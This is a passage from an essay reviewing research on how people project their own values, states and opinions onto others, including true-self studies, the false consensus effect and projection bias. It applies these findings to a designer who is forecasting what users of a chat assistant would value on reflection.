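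If people assume that the true self is good, those who disagree about what is good should also disagree about what someone is like deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. Their first study, with 130 participants, described people who had changed, such as a neglectful father who became a loving one or the reverse. Participants were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better. In the second study, with 201 participants, liberals and conservatives each attributed changes more to the true self when the changes matched their own politics.

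The third study set a person's feelings against their beliefs. In one version, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In the other, he is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. In both, he runs a seminar that teaches people to resist feelings like his own. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, give the percentages for the two most relevant answers:

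| What belongs to Mark's true self | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Mark: only his attraction to men | 57% | 26% |
| Evangelical Mark: both the attraction and the belief that it is wrong | 30% | 42% |
| Humanist Mark: only his negative feelings | 38% | 68% |
| Humanist Mark: both the feelings and the belief that homosexuality is acceptable | 43% | 20% |

Each political group was more likely to exclude the part of Mark it disapproved of from his true self. If people simply located the true self in feelings, or in considered beliefs, the two groups should have given similar answers. The tendency was far from universal, since 38% of liberals thought the humanist's negative feelings alone expressed who he really was.

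A related experiment on what a person values appears in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), which takes it from earlier work by Knobe and Erica Roedder. In one story, Jim believes in racial discrimination but sometimes feels a pull toward treating people equally. He acts on it at times and wishes he could stop. Participants tended to say that Jim values racial equality. In the other story, Jim believes in equality but feels a pull toward discrimination, and participants tended to say that he does not value discrimination. Jim rejects the urge on reflection in both stories. Many philosophers hold that valuing something requires approving of it on reflection, which would mean that Jim does not value what he feels pulled toward in either story.

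The belief that "deep down they value what I value" is the closest laboratory analogue of the bias that worries a designer. Someone forecasting a person's considered values tries to set aside that person's ignorance, habits and social pressures and see what remains. Participants judging Mark or Jim did something similar, and the values they attributed to him tended to match their own, even when they had read what he believed. The person being judged also can't easily correct such a judgment, because the judge can attribute any protest to the surface self.

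It is still only an analogue, because the participants were not asked to forecast anything and the researchers specified no idealization procedure, so no answer could turn out to be accurate or inaccurate. Some participants may have meant "deep down he is good" as a kindness. Others may have reasoned that Jim would give up his racism if he knew the facts, which is a forecast and could well be true. The experiments show that people's own values influence their judgments of others, but not how often those judgments are wrong.

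The influence itself is well established. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. The table gives partial eta squared with 95% confidence intervals. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside.

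| Factor | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, choice between true and surface self | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Good or bad change, rating scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The general preference for good changes shrank, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study with a larger sample. The political effect, which matters more here, became much larger. On a nine-point scale, liberals rated liberal changes 6.11 on average and conservative changes 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63. Part of the growth may come from a change in method. The original study made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", whereas Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent or something else and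 excluded the 171 who did. Some of the "liberal" changes, such as a greedy person becoming generous, would also please most conservatives, which may be why conservatives rated liberal changes overall above the scale's midpoint.

Not every story fitted the pattern. When participants had to choose between the true and surface self, 44% attributed a boss's change for the better to the true self, while 59% attributed a boss's change for the worse to it. Participants also rated their own true selves as better than the average person's (83 against 72 on a scale from 0 to 100), so people may judge themselves and others less evenly than the earlier review suggested.

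Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people generally assume others are good deep down. They asked 307 people about Tom, a racist who sees a Black man fall in the street. In some versions Tom spits on him, and in others he acts out of character and helps him up. Tom's background also varied. Either his parents taught him to respect everyone and he chose racism as an adult, or they raised him on an isolated island where he learned to be racist. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the Tom who chose racism 6.6 for blame when he spat and only 4.3 for praise when he helped. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that if people attributed good acts to the true self and bad acts to something outside it, they should have been at least as ready to praise as to blame. They admit that spitting on someone may simply be much worse than helping him up is good. But they point to a well-known experiment with a similar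 result, in which people said that an executive who was indifferent to the environment harmed it intentionally but did not say that he helped it intentionally.

They propose instead that people give others the benefit of the doubt when an outside explanation for bad behavior is readily available. A racist upbringing is such an explanation, and it reduced the blame for spitting to 5.5. It also made participants less inclined to say that the spitting expressed Tom's true self, but had no such effect when he helped. Faraci and Shoemaker leave open whether this amends the theory that people see others as good deep down or replaces it.

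The difference affects which forecasts should worry designers most. A designer can easily find outside explanations for a user's objections. Suppose a man says he prefers the assistant's company to other people's. The designer can attribute this to an app built to hold his attention and conclude that he really wants friends. If a woman says she would like help seeing her friends more often, the designer probably won't wonder whether she only feels pressure to seem sociable. Either explanation could be correct, but the designer looks for one only when she dislikes the user's answer.

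Observers' own values still matter under this alternative too, because their politics determines which part of Mark needs an excuse. As Faraci and Shoemaker apply the alternative to his case, conservatives excuse his attraction as an unruly emotion, while liberals excuse his disapproval as the product of his upbringing.

### What Jesus would think today

Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, asked American Christians what Jesus would think about current politics if he were alive. American Christians know much more about Jesus than participants in the true-self studies knew about the strangers they judged, whom they had read a few sentences about. They also regard his views as better than their own. The question resembles a forecast at the ideal limit of reflection, because it concerns an idealized judge whom nobody can consult.

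The researchers surveyed 1,256 people online, of whom 787 were Christian. They dropped those who rated Fox News as more liberal than CNN, treating that answer as a sign of inattention. They also excluded from the comparison people at the exact midpoint of the political scale, which ran from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative).

| Average political position | Liberal Christians | Conservative Christians | Gap |
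|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 20.75 | 77.09 | 56.34 |
| Jesus's, in their estimate | 26.98 | 72.82 | 45.84 |

For every 10 points by which the groups' own positions differed, the positions they attributed to Jesus differed by about 8. The correlation between a person's own position and the one they attributed to him was 0.70. It rose to 0.76 among those who called Christianity very central to their identity, so caring more about Jesus did not make people rely less on their own views.

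Their estimates of Jesus's views still differed from their own opinions. Liberals thought he would be more conservative than they were on abortion and gay marriage, while conservatives thought he would be more liberal than they were on taxing the rich to help the poor and on the treatment of illegal immigrants. Scripture and church teaching evidently limited what people could attribute to him. A designer forecasting the considered values of users she has never met faces fewer such limits.

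Liberals thought Jesus would be even more liberal than they were about taxes and immigrants, and conservatives thought he would be even more conservative than they were about abortion and gay marriage. These were the issues each side cared about most. If people think about idealized users in the same way, a designer who mildly favors nudging could predict that users would, on reflection, want more of it than she does.

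The survey can't establish how much of the match comes from projection. Some Christians may have formed their politics from what they believe about Jesus, and families and churches shape both sets of beliefs. Ross and colleagues think that people partly adjust their picture of Jesus to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with him, but they acknowledge that correlations can't show which causes which. They also cite experiments by Nicholas Epley and others in which people relied on their own beliefs more when estimating God's views than when estimating the average American's.

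Believers may not notice how much their images of God differ. *The faces of God in America* (2018), a later study of how American Christians imagine God's face, found differences in features they often assume they agree on. The phrase "what users would want on reflection" can hide a similar disagreement. Two designers can both approve it as part of a value target when one expects it to mean more nudging and the other expects it to mean none.

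## False consensus and when one's own view is good evidence

A designer who has thought hard about the chat-assistant rule and come to favor it knows the result of one person's reflection, which is a small piece of evidence about what other people would conclude. The false consensus effect is the gap between how common a view seems to people who hold it and to people who reject it. Some of that gap reflects good reasoning from this kind of evidence, though psychologists long treated the effect as proof that people rely on it too much.

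Nearly all the experiments asked about other people's present opinions and choices, not about how far reflection would move them.

### The sandwich-board experiment

Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a sandwich board, which said "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse and still get their course credit. After choosing in private, each student estimated how many others would agree to wear the board.

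| Sign | Share who agreed | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Average of the two | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

The effect is defined by comparing the two groups' estimates, so despite its name, it doesn't require people to overestimate how many others agree with them. Students who agreed to advertise Joe's underestimated how many others would do the same by about 9 points. Those who refused were further off, by about 27 points for either sign. Ross and colleagues point out that a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he still shows the effect if he finds it less odd than the rest of us do.

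The results were similar when 104 other students only imagined the request. A questionnaire had 34 usable questions about students' habits, traits and opinions. On 32 of them, students who gave a particular answer thought it was more common than other students did, though the difference was often small. Supporters of women's liberation thought that 57% of college students supported it, while non-supporters thought that 33% did. But students to the left of center estimated that 60% of students were on the left, and everyone else estimated 58%. None of the questions about everyday activities, such as playing tennis, produced a significant difference.

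The students also judged the character of one person who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the person who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Similarly, a designer who likes being nudged could see an objection to nudging as a sign of an unusual personality, and leave out people who object when she pictures a typical user.

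The effect is easy to reproduce. In one of the original stories, a supermarket asks a shopper to sign a release so that it can use footage of them praising the store in a commercial. Students who would sign estimated that 76% of their peers would, while those who would refuse estimated 57%. When researchers later gave the story to 7,205 people, the two averages were 69% and 43%. In 1985, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found an average correlation of 0.31, a moderate effect. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári explain in *False Consensus Effect* that the size of the effect depended on how many choices participants had to make and whether they made them before or after estimating what others would do.

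Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, concluded that people project more onto groups they belong to than onto other groups. Riketta and Sacramento (2008), in *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*, report that across 48 studies, the average correlation between how people described themselves and how they described a group was 0.46 for their own group and 0.13 for groups they did not belong to. In Riketta and Sacramento's own two experiments, participants saw another group as more like themselves when it was cooperating with their group than when the two were competing. A designer might therefore rely on her own view more when she thinks of users as partners than as people trying to misuse the product, even if she has learned nothing new about what they value.

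### Why people with different views should give different estimates

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 to calling the effect false. If two groups give different estimates, at least one must be wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone has reasoned badly. People who agreed to wear the board and people who refused each have evidence that the other group lacks, namely their own choice.

Suppose the designer knows nothing about how common support for the rule is, so every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely to her. Call the true share *p*. A randomly chosen person supports the rule with probability *p*. If the designer is such a person, her own "yes" makes each possible value of *p* more or less likely in proportion to *p* itself, which gives a probability density of 2*p*. Her best estimate of the share is the average of *p* under that density:

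∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

If she had said no, the density would have been 2(1 − *p*) and the estimate 1/3. Two people who reason perfectly from opposite answers should therefore differ by 33 points. In the sandwich-board experiment, the average estimates were 62% and 33%, a gap of 29 points.

More generally, someone who has seen *n* randomly chosen answers, *k* of them yes, should estimate the share of yes answers at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose the designer learns that 10 of 20 random users said yes. If she also says yes, she has 11 yeses among 21 answers and should estimate 12/23, or 52%. If she says no, she should estimate 11/23, or 48%. Her own answer changes the estimate by only about 4 points. With *m* answers from other people, the justified gap between the two estimates is 1/(*m* + 3), however those answers split.

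| Random answers from other people | Justified gap between "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points |
| 1 | 25 points |
| 3 | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points |
| 100 | 1 point |

Dawes (1999) later observed that people call this ordinary inference from one case to a population the "false consensus effect" when the case is oneself. Vanberg (2019) generalizes the argument in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*. Rational people's beliefs about others will be correlated with their own behavior whenever the traits behind that behavior come from a common, unknown distribution. Researchers therefore can't infer from this correlation that people's beliefs about others cause their behavior.

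The weak point in Dawes's defense of the early results is the assumption that people start out knowing nothing about their peers. Stanford students had met many other Stanford students. The 18-point gap in the original supermarket story would be justified if what a student already knew was as informative as answers from two or three randomly chosen students. If it was as informative as 20 such answers, the gap was about four times too large. The early studies can't settle this because the researchers didn't measure what the students already knew.

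Good reasoning also doesn't prevent systematic error. Suppose 50% of users support the rule and everyone on the design team does. If each member correctly applies Dawes's calculation to their own answer alone, they will all estimate 67%, which is 17 points too high.

### Whether people go beyond the justified gap

Researchers can test for bias by giving everyone the same information about other people. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimate how many of the Stanford students had agreed to take part. They then asked the students to suppose they had met one person from the study, then three, and finally 20, all of whom had agreed. Students who would have worn the board initially gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not. After 20 people, the gap was still 15 points. Krueger and Clement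 calculated that a gap of 4.55 points would have been justified, counting a student's own choice as one of the 20. Counting it as a 21st gives 4.35.

Both groups also learned far too little from the 20 people. Their final estimates were 67% and 52%, although 20 unanimous answers justify an estimate of about 95%. In a parallel task, 97 students imagined drawing chips from an urn that held red and blue chips in unknown proportions. After one blue chip, the estimate should rise from 50% to 67%, but three-quarters of the students left it at 50%. People who ignore a single chip but rely heavily on their own single choice are probably not doing Dawes's calculation, though they may come close to the right answer for another reason.

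A second experiment used the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Participants said whether they agreed, then saw the answer of another person, whom they believed a computer had picked at random. Their own answer shifted their final estimates by 21 points, while the other person's answer shifted them by less than 10. When the two answers conflicted, they should roughly have canceled out, but people who agreed with the statement still estimated 59% agreement and people who disagreed estimated 47%. Participants expected the other person to project too, predicting that someone who agreed would give an estimate 17 or 18 points higher than someone who disagreed, but recognizing this bias in a stranger barely changed their own estimates.

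Other experiments found no bias, or the reverse bias, when participants could see real choices and earn money for accuracy. In Engelmann and Strobel's *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2001), groups of 16 people made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment now or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected group members, then estimated those of the remaining 11. They gave their own choice less weight than a single choice they had been shown.

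In *The False Consensus Effect*, the same researchers (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) made the bias reappear. They put 128 students into groups of four and gave each student 10 euros. Each member could start a lottery, which took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had started a lottery, and an exact guess earned 15 euros.

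Some students saw how many people in their own four-person group had started a lottery. All four members then knew the same four choices, so a student's own choice should not have affected their estimate. In seven of the nine groups whose members had chosen differently, students who had started a lottery gave lower estimates than those who had not, which is the opposite of false consensus.

Other students saw only how much money they now had, but they could work out from it what their group had done. For example, someone who had not started a lottery and ended up with 24 euros could infer that all three other members had. Yet in each of the ten groups with mixed choices, the students who had started a lottery gave the higher estimates. They had the same information as the students who saw the choices, and the same 15 euros at stake, but they had to notice that their payment revealed it. Most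 apparently didn't notice this, since they spent less time on their estimates than those students (59 seconds against 77), and of the 11 who mentioned using their group's choices, 10 had worked them out correctly.

The two research teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Krueger and Clement paid nothing for accuracy and asked people to imagine meeting participants in a study, which may have made the 20 answers easy to disregard. Engelmann and Strobel displayed real choices moments before the estimate. A designer forecasting what people would value after reflection usually has less to go on than either set of participants, because no list of other people's reflected views exists. At best she has complaints, interviews and usage records, which she would have to think to look at and then interpret. The lottery students fell back on their own choices under similar conditions.

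Removing the bias did not make people more accurate. The students who saw their group's choices missed the correct number by 3.08 people on average, compared with 2.71 for those who saw only their payment. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that the first group relied too much on what they had seen. People can give too much weight to a sample of four as easily as to their own choice.

### When more projection would help

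Projecting less can also make a forecast worse. Stephen Hoch argued in 1987 that people's own opinions are often a useful guide to other people's, and that many of his participants would have predicted others more accurately if they had projected more. Most people are in the majority on most questions, almost by definition. Someone with no other information does best to assume they are in the majority every time, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

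It is harder to know how strongly to project. In an example from Krueger and Clement, 70% of moviegoers like actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D. A person who likes A, B and C but not D reasonably guesses that the first three are more popular than the fourth. If she guesses 80% for each of the first three and 20% for D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points, so she tends to overestimate the popularity of actors she likes relative to the one she doesn't. The correlation between her preferences and her errors is 0.66, and Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation of this kind a truly false consensus effect. If she guesses 60%, 60%, 60% and 40%, her errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. She has ranked the actors the same way but projected slightly too little.

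They measured it in 122 undergraduates at Brown University, who said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many adults in general would agree. The correlation between the students' answers and their errors averaged 0.16, so the students projected too strongly overall. But projection also gave their estimates what little accuracy they had. The estimates correlated with the actual percentages at only 0.07, and this fell to 0.01 once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

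Students whose answers were typical of the population would have gained most from projecting, but they projected no more than the others. The correlation between how typical a student's answers were and how strongly that student projected was 0.003. The students evidently didn't know how typical they were.

The students in this experiment may have overshot partly because they treated themselves as a random sample of adults, though they were undergraduates at one university. The actual percentages had a standard deviation of 16 points, and a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when opinion is near an even split, so a randomly chosen adult's answers should have correlated with the percentages at about 0.16/0.5 = 0.32. The students' own answers correlated with them at 0.18.

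### What selection does to the weight of one's own view

Dawes's calculation gives the designer's own view the same weight as the view of one random user, but she was not chosen at random. She studied certain subjects, took a certain job and works among people who did the same. If she took the job because she already believed that technology should bring people together, she would probably favor the rule whatever most users thought, so her support would be weak evidence of their views.

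Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer has a 30% chance of answering as a random user would and a 70% chance of favoring the rule regardless because of her professional outlook. Every level of support among users is again equally likely before anyone answers. The estimates below treat each designer's answer as independent of the others', given the true level of support.

| What the designers say | Estimated support if they are random users | Estimated support with selection |
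|---|---|---|
| One designer favors the rule | 67% | 53% |
| One designer opposes the rule | 33% | 33% |
| Ten designers all favor the rule | 92% | 74% |

With selection, one designer's support moves the estimate only 3 points from 50%, but her opposition moves it the full 17, because her outlook would never have produced that answer. If a designer concludes, against the habits of her profession, that the assistant should leave lonely users alone, she gives her colleagues better evidence about users than another supporter could.

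The last row probably still gives too much weight to the ten designers' agreement, because colleagues' answers are rarely independent. If all ten favor the rule because of one influential talk, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one designer's support.

Culture can have the same effect as a profession. A designer from a country where adults usually live apart from their parents may conclude after long thought that dependence on family is something to outgrow. Even if she reflected carefully and honestly, her conclusion could be weak evidence about users in a country where three generations share a house. The weight her view deserves varies by question. Her wish not to be deceived by the assistant is probably much better evidence about those users, because it depends less on where she grew up.

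Temperament matters especially for considered values, because it can influence how people reflect as well as the opinions they start with. People who choose work that involves writing principles may enjoy abstract argument and change their minds when they meet a good one. Other users given the same material might respond mostly to a neighbor's story. Even if the designer began with the average user's opinions, she could reach different conclusions after reflection than the average user would.

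She also may not have followed the idealization procedure that her forecast is about. Suppose the forecast concerns a day of balanced briefing and discussion with strangers. She has thought about the rule at work for five years, but until she goes through such a day herself, she is guessing at her own result as well as everyone else's and doesn't have even one observation.

Political professionals appear to give their own views too much weight even where better evidence exists. In *The people think what I think*, Furnas and LaPira (2024) studied lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and other unelected members of the American political elite. According to the summary by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, those who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about 10 points, while those who strongly opposed it underestimated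 support by about as much, a gap of about 20 points. If they had seen a poll of 1,000 random people, their own views would justify a gap of about a tenth of a point.

### Errors in the opposite direction

People can also underestimate how many others share their views. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one opinion but believe that most others hold a different one. It can persist because people who keep quiet about their doubts take everyone else's silence for agreement. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many similar men did.

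Pluralistic ignorance and the false consensus effect can occur together, as Ross and colleagues noted in 1977. Suppose 80% of users privately want the assistant to encourage them to see friends, but few admit to being lonely. Supporters estimate that 50% of users want this encouragement, and opponents estimate that 30% do. The 20-point gap is a false consensus effect, but both estimates are far too low. Supporters who lowered their estimate to correct for false consensus would move further from the truth.

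The distinction also affects how to interpret a deliberative poll or any other process that includes discussion. If users learn from each other that loneliness is common, public support for the rule could rise quickly even if no one's private view changes. A forecaster who estimated initial support from what people said aloud would then overestimate how much reflection changes people's views.

*Misperceptions about Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2021) gives the best overall picture of such errors. It reviews 79 papers, mostly in economics, that measured beliefs about other people outside the laboratory, on subjects from immigration to tax evasion. It counts a belief as correct if it falls within half a standard deviation of the truth. Only about a fifth of the beliefs were correct for most respondents, and more than 30% were wrong for over three-quarters of respondents.

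Respondents' errors were also mostly on the same side of the truth. People's own attitudes strongly predicted what they thought others' attitudes were, as the false consensus effect implies. Their errors were much larger about other groups than about their own groups. Bursztyn and Yang say that stereotypes, wishful thinking and pluralistic ignorance could each explain parts of this pattern, but that most of the studies can't separate these explanations. They also warn that researchers may prefer to study subjects on which people are badly wrong, and that journals may prefer to publish those studies. The review therefore can't establish how often people are wrong about others in general.

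People often assume that others are morally worse than they are. Narciso, Mendonça and Mata, in *A Meta-Analysis of Self–Other Differences in Prejudice*, found that people attribute more prejudice to others than to themselves, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. This difference varied greatly between studies. Some of it may come from people understating their own prejudice, in which case they could be judging others more accurately than themselves.

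The error is more striking across political lines. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear and colleagues (2024) asked US Democrats and Republicans how many people in the other party approve of acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as embezzlement and child pornography. Both sides overestimated the number. This goes further than the exaggerated disagreement that Robinson and colleagues found in the abortion debate, because the two parties already agree that these acts are wrong.

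A designer who makes this mistake might overlook values that people already share. She might expect her political opponents to accept a rule against helping people embezzle only after long reflection, or decide that no value target could cover both camps. A survey of their present views would show that they already accept the rule.

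## Projection of one's present state onto others

Projection bias is the tendency to predict what other people want as if they were partly in one's own current state, despite knowing that their state is different and roughly how it affects what people want. Suppose a designer works on the chat-assistant rule at eleven in the morning, after breakfast with her family, and pictures a user who is alone and awake at two in the morning. She realizes that he will be less keen than she is on a suggestion to call a friend. If she projects, she adjusts her forecast in the right direction but not far enough. This differs from relying on her own opinion because she knows little about users, which may be sound reasoning, as Dawes pointed out.

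People make the same mistake about their own later selves, and economists wrote the standard formula for that case.

### The formula

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, write u(c, s) for the value of an experience c to a person in state s. The state could be hunger, mood or addiction. If s is the forecaster's present state and s′ is the state she is trying to predict, her prediction is:

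(1 − α) u(c, s′) + α u(c, s)

(The paper swaps the two letters.) The number α, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects the other state to feel exactly like her own.

To apply this to another person, let c be the suggestion to call a friend, valued on a scale from 0 to 100. It is worth 80 to the designer in her state and 20 to the user in his. With α = 0.4, she predicts:

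0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 12 + 32 = 44

She has adjusted by 36 of the 60 points that separate them, so her forecast is 24 points too high. She could correct her forecast to 20 if she knew α, but she doesn't. Colleagues who share her state and project as much as she does would make the same 24-point error, so the error is systematic among them.

The experiments below concern hunger, ownership and tiredness. None tested whether people also project when they differ from others in how much they have reflected. If so, a designer who had not yet thought a question through would expect other people's considered values to resemble her own unreflective ones more than they do.

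Loewenstein and colleagues take one of their clearest examples from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry.

| Share who chose an unhealthy snack | Would be hungry next week | Would be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
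| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If the 78% and 26% are what people want when hungry and when full, both groups that expected their state to change adjusted in the right direction but too little. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full adjusted by 36 of the 52 percentage points between those figures, which gives an α of about 0.3. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry adjusted by 30, which gives an α of about 0.4. These values are rough because the formula describes how much people value something, not what share of them choose it.

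In one experiment, participants who owned a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while those without one would pay $1.85. The experimenters then offered rewards for accurately guessing the other group's price. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each group's guess was a little over halfway from its own price to the other group's.

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a single α is too simple. It implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining both conditions. It also cannot describe a case where full people imagine hunger well but hungry people imagine fullness badly. The formula also assumes that people know which way their tastes will change. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception, since people expect to get used to it but often become more irritated.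 If the designer expected users to get used to nudges and they grew tired of them instead, the formula would not describe her mistake.

### Fresh and tired workers

The most direct test of projection onto other people is in *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023). They recruited 1,566 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a dull job, counting how often a given symbol appeared in a grid of 150 symbols. Each grid took about 75 seconds.

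In the main comparison, about half of the participants who served as workers did 5 grids (the fresh workers) and the rest did 20 (the tired workers). They then said how many more they would do for a bonus. Fresh workers said they would do 21.3 more for $2, or 10.64 per dollar, and tired workers said they would do 20.4 more for $3, or 6.81 per dollar.

Other participants, called "predictors", guessed these averages and earned 50 cents for each guess within 5 grids of the truth. They also did 20 grids themselves. The researchers randomly varied whether predictors first guessed after 5 or 20 grids, and which workers they guessed about.

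| Predictors and workers | Average guess, grids per dollar | Truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh predictors, fresh workers | 10.81 | 10.64 | +2% |
| Tired predictors, tired workers | 6.65 | 6.81 | −2% |
| Fresh predictors, tired workers | 10.22 | 6.81 | +50% |
| Tired predictors, fresh workers | 8.44 | 10.64 | −21% |

Predictors were accurate on average about people in their own state but wrong about people in the other state. The 50% error overstates the effect of projection, because fresh predictors had not yet done 20 grids and may not have known how tedious the job would become. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimate that projection accounts for 21 percentage points of the error and ignorance of the tedium for the other 29, assuming that fresh and tired predictors project equally.

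Tired predictors didn't have this excuse, because they had been fresh less than half an hour earlier, when the researchers stopped them to say they would have to predict what fresh workers did. Dawes's argument doesn't excuse them either. It would justify using their attitude when fresh as evidence about fresh workers, but not their attitude when tired.

After doing 5 grids, one group of predictors guessed that fresh workers would do 21.6 more grids for $2, which was almost exactly right. When asked again after 15 more grids, they lowered their guess to 17.4, although nothing about the fresh workers had changed. The number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by about a quarter. People who said they were extremely confident in at least one guess revised their first guess by 27% on average after becoming tired, compared with 15% for everyone else.

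Another group of predictors did not fit the pattern. They had first guessed about tired workers while fresh, and their guesses were far too high. When they later guessed about fresh workers while tired, their average was 11.24 grids per dollar, slightly above the truth. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the high first guess raised the second. If so, a forecaster's earlier answers can hide projection as well as add to it.

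The researchers also asked 298 fresh workers to predict how many more grids they themselves would do for $3 after finishing 20. They predicted 22.1 and later chose 17.0, an overestimate of 30%. Fresh workers had overestimated how many grids other tired workers would do by 50%, which suggests that people project more onto others than onto their own future selves. The comparison is uncertain because people probably know more about how a dull job will affect them than how it will affect strangers. The workers who made a prediction were also willing to do fewer grids once tired than workers who hadn't made one (17.0 against 20.4), and the reason can't be determined from this experiment. Compared with the 20.4, the self-predictions were only 8% too high.

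These were forecasts of what other people choose now, in a state that the researchers had described exactly. Tiredness is also a bodily feeling, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch allow that people may project less when a difference in preferences has a less physical cause. A designer's forecasts may therefore be distorted less by disagreeing with users about privacy than by being rested in the morning when the users are tired at night.

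### Expecting one's own values to stay the same

People may also misjudge how much values change over the years. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gave that name to a tendency to underestimate how much one will change in future. In its study of values, 2,717 visitors to the website of a French television program rated the importance of ten values, such as success, security and pleasure. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The study compared predictions at each age with the memories of people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories of the same decade of life. At every stage of adulthood, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but did not disappear.

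Similar studies of personality and preferences gave the same result. In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favorite band in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to see a concert next week by their favorite band from ten years ago.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on memories instead of measuring change, since people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer for personality. In a separate survey that tested Americans twice, about ten years apart, the agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In their own sample, the agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. They made no such check for values.

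The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another objection, which applies even if the memories are accurate. As Berreby explains it, a person can expect to change and still answer "the same" to every specific question. Suppose each of five preferences, such as favorite food and favorite music, independently has a 30% chance of changing in ten years. "The same" is the best guess for each one, but the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Ratings have the same problem. Someone who now rates security at 5, and thinks the rating in ten years is equally likely to be 4 or 6, should predict 5. The researchers would record this as a prediction of no change, though the person is sure the rating will change. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked another 1,163 people about how much they had changed "as a person" overall and how much they would, and again found less expected change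 than remembered change. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to that result, but the result still depends on memory.

Two teams later tested the illusion by comparing predicted and actual changes in life satisfaction, rather than values, and reached opposite conclusions from the same American survey. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 adults who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. The average prediction was 8.20, but the average rating was 7.98 at first and 7.94 about nine years later, so people on average expected an improvement that didn't happen. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that an average can stay level while individual ratings rise and fall. When they measured how far each person's rating moved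 in either direction, they found that people had underestimated it. Busseri and Harris (2020) published a response.

Both teams' summaries fit the individual-level figures that Harris and Busseri reported. About 38% of people predicted the size of the change correctly, 26% expected too much and 36% expected too little. Most people were therefore accurate or expected too much change, but among those who were wrong, more expected too little than too much.

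Random variation in people's answers also makes this kind of comparison hard to interpret. Someone whose satisfaction never changes might answer 7 in one survey and 8 in the next, depending on the day. That difference counts as change, whereas a prediction made in the same sitting as the first rating is less affected by such variation. The same problem affects the 0.52 for personality. The illusion is therefore plausible for values but much less certain than its fame suggests, and its size is unknown.

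### Predicting how other people's tastes will change

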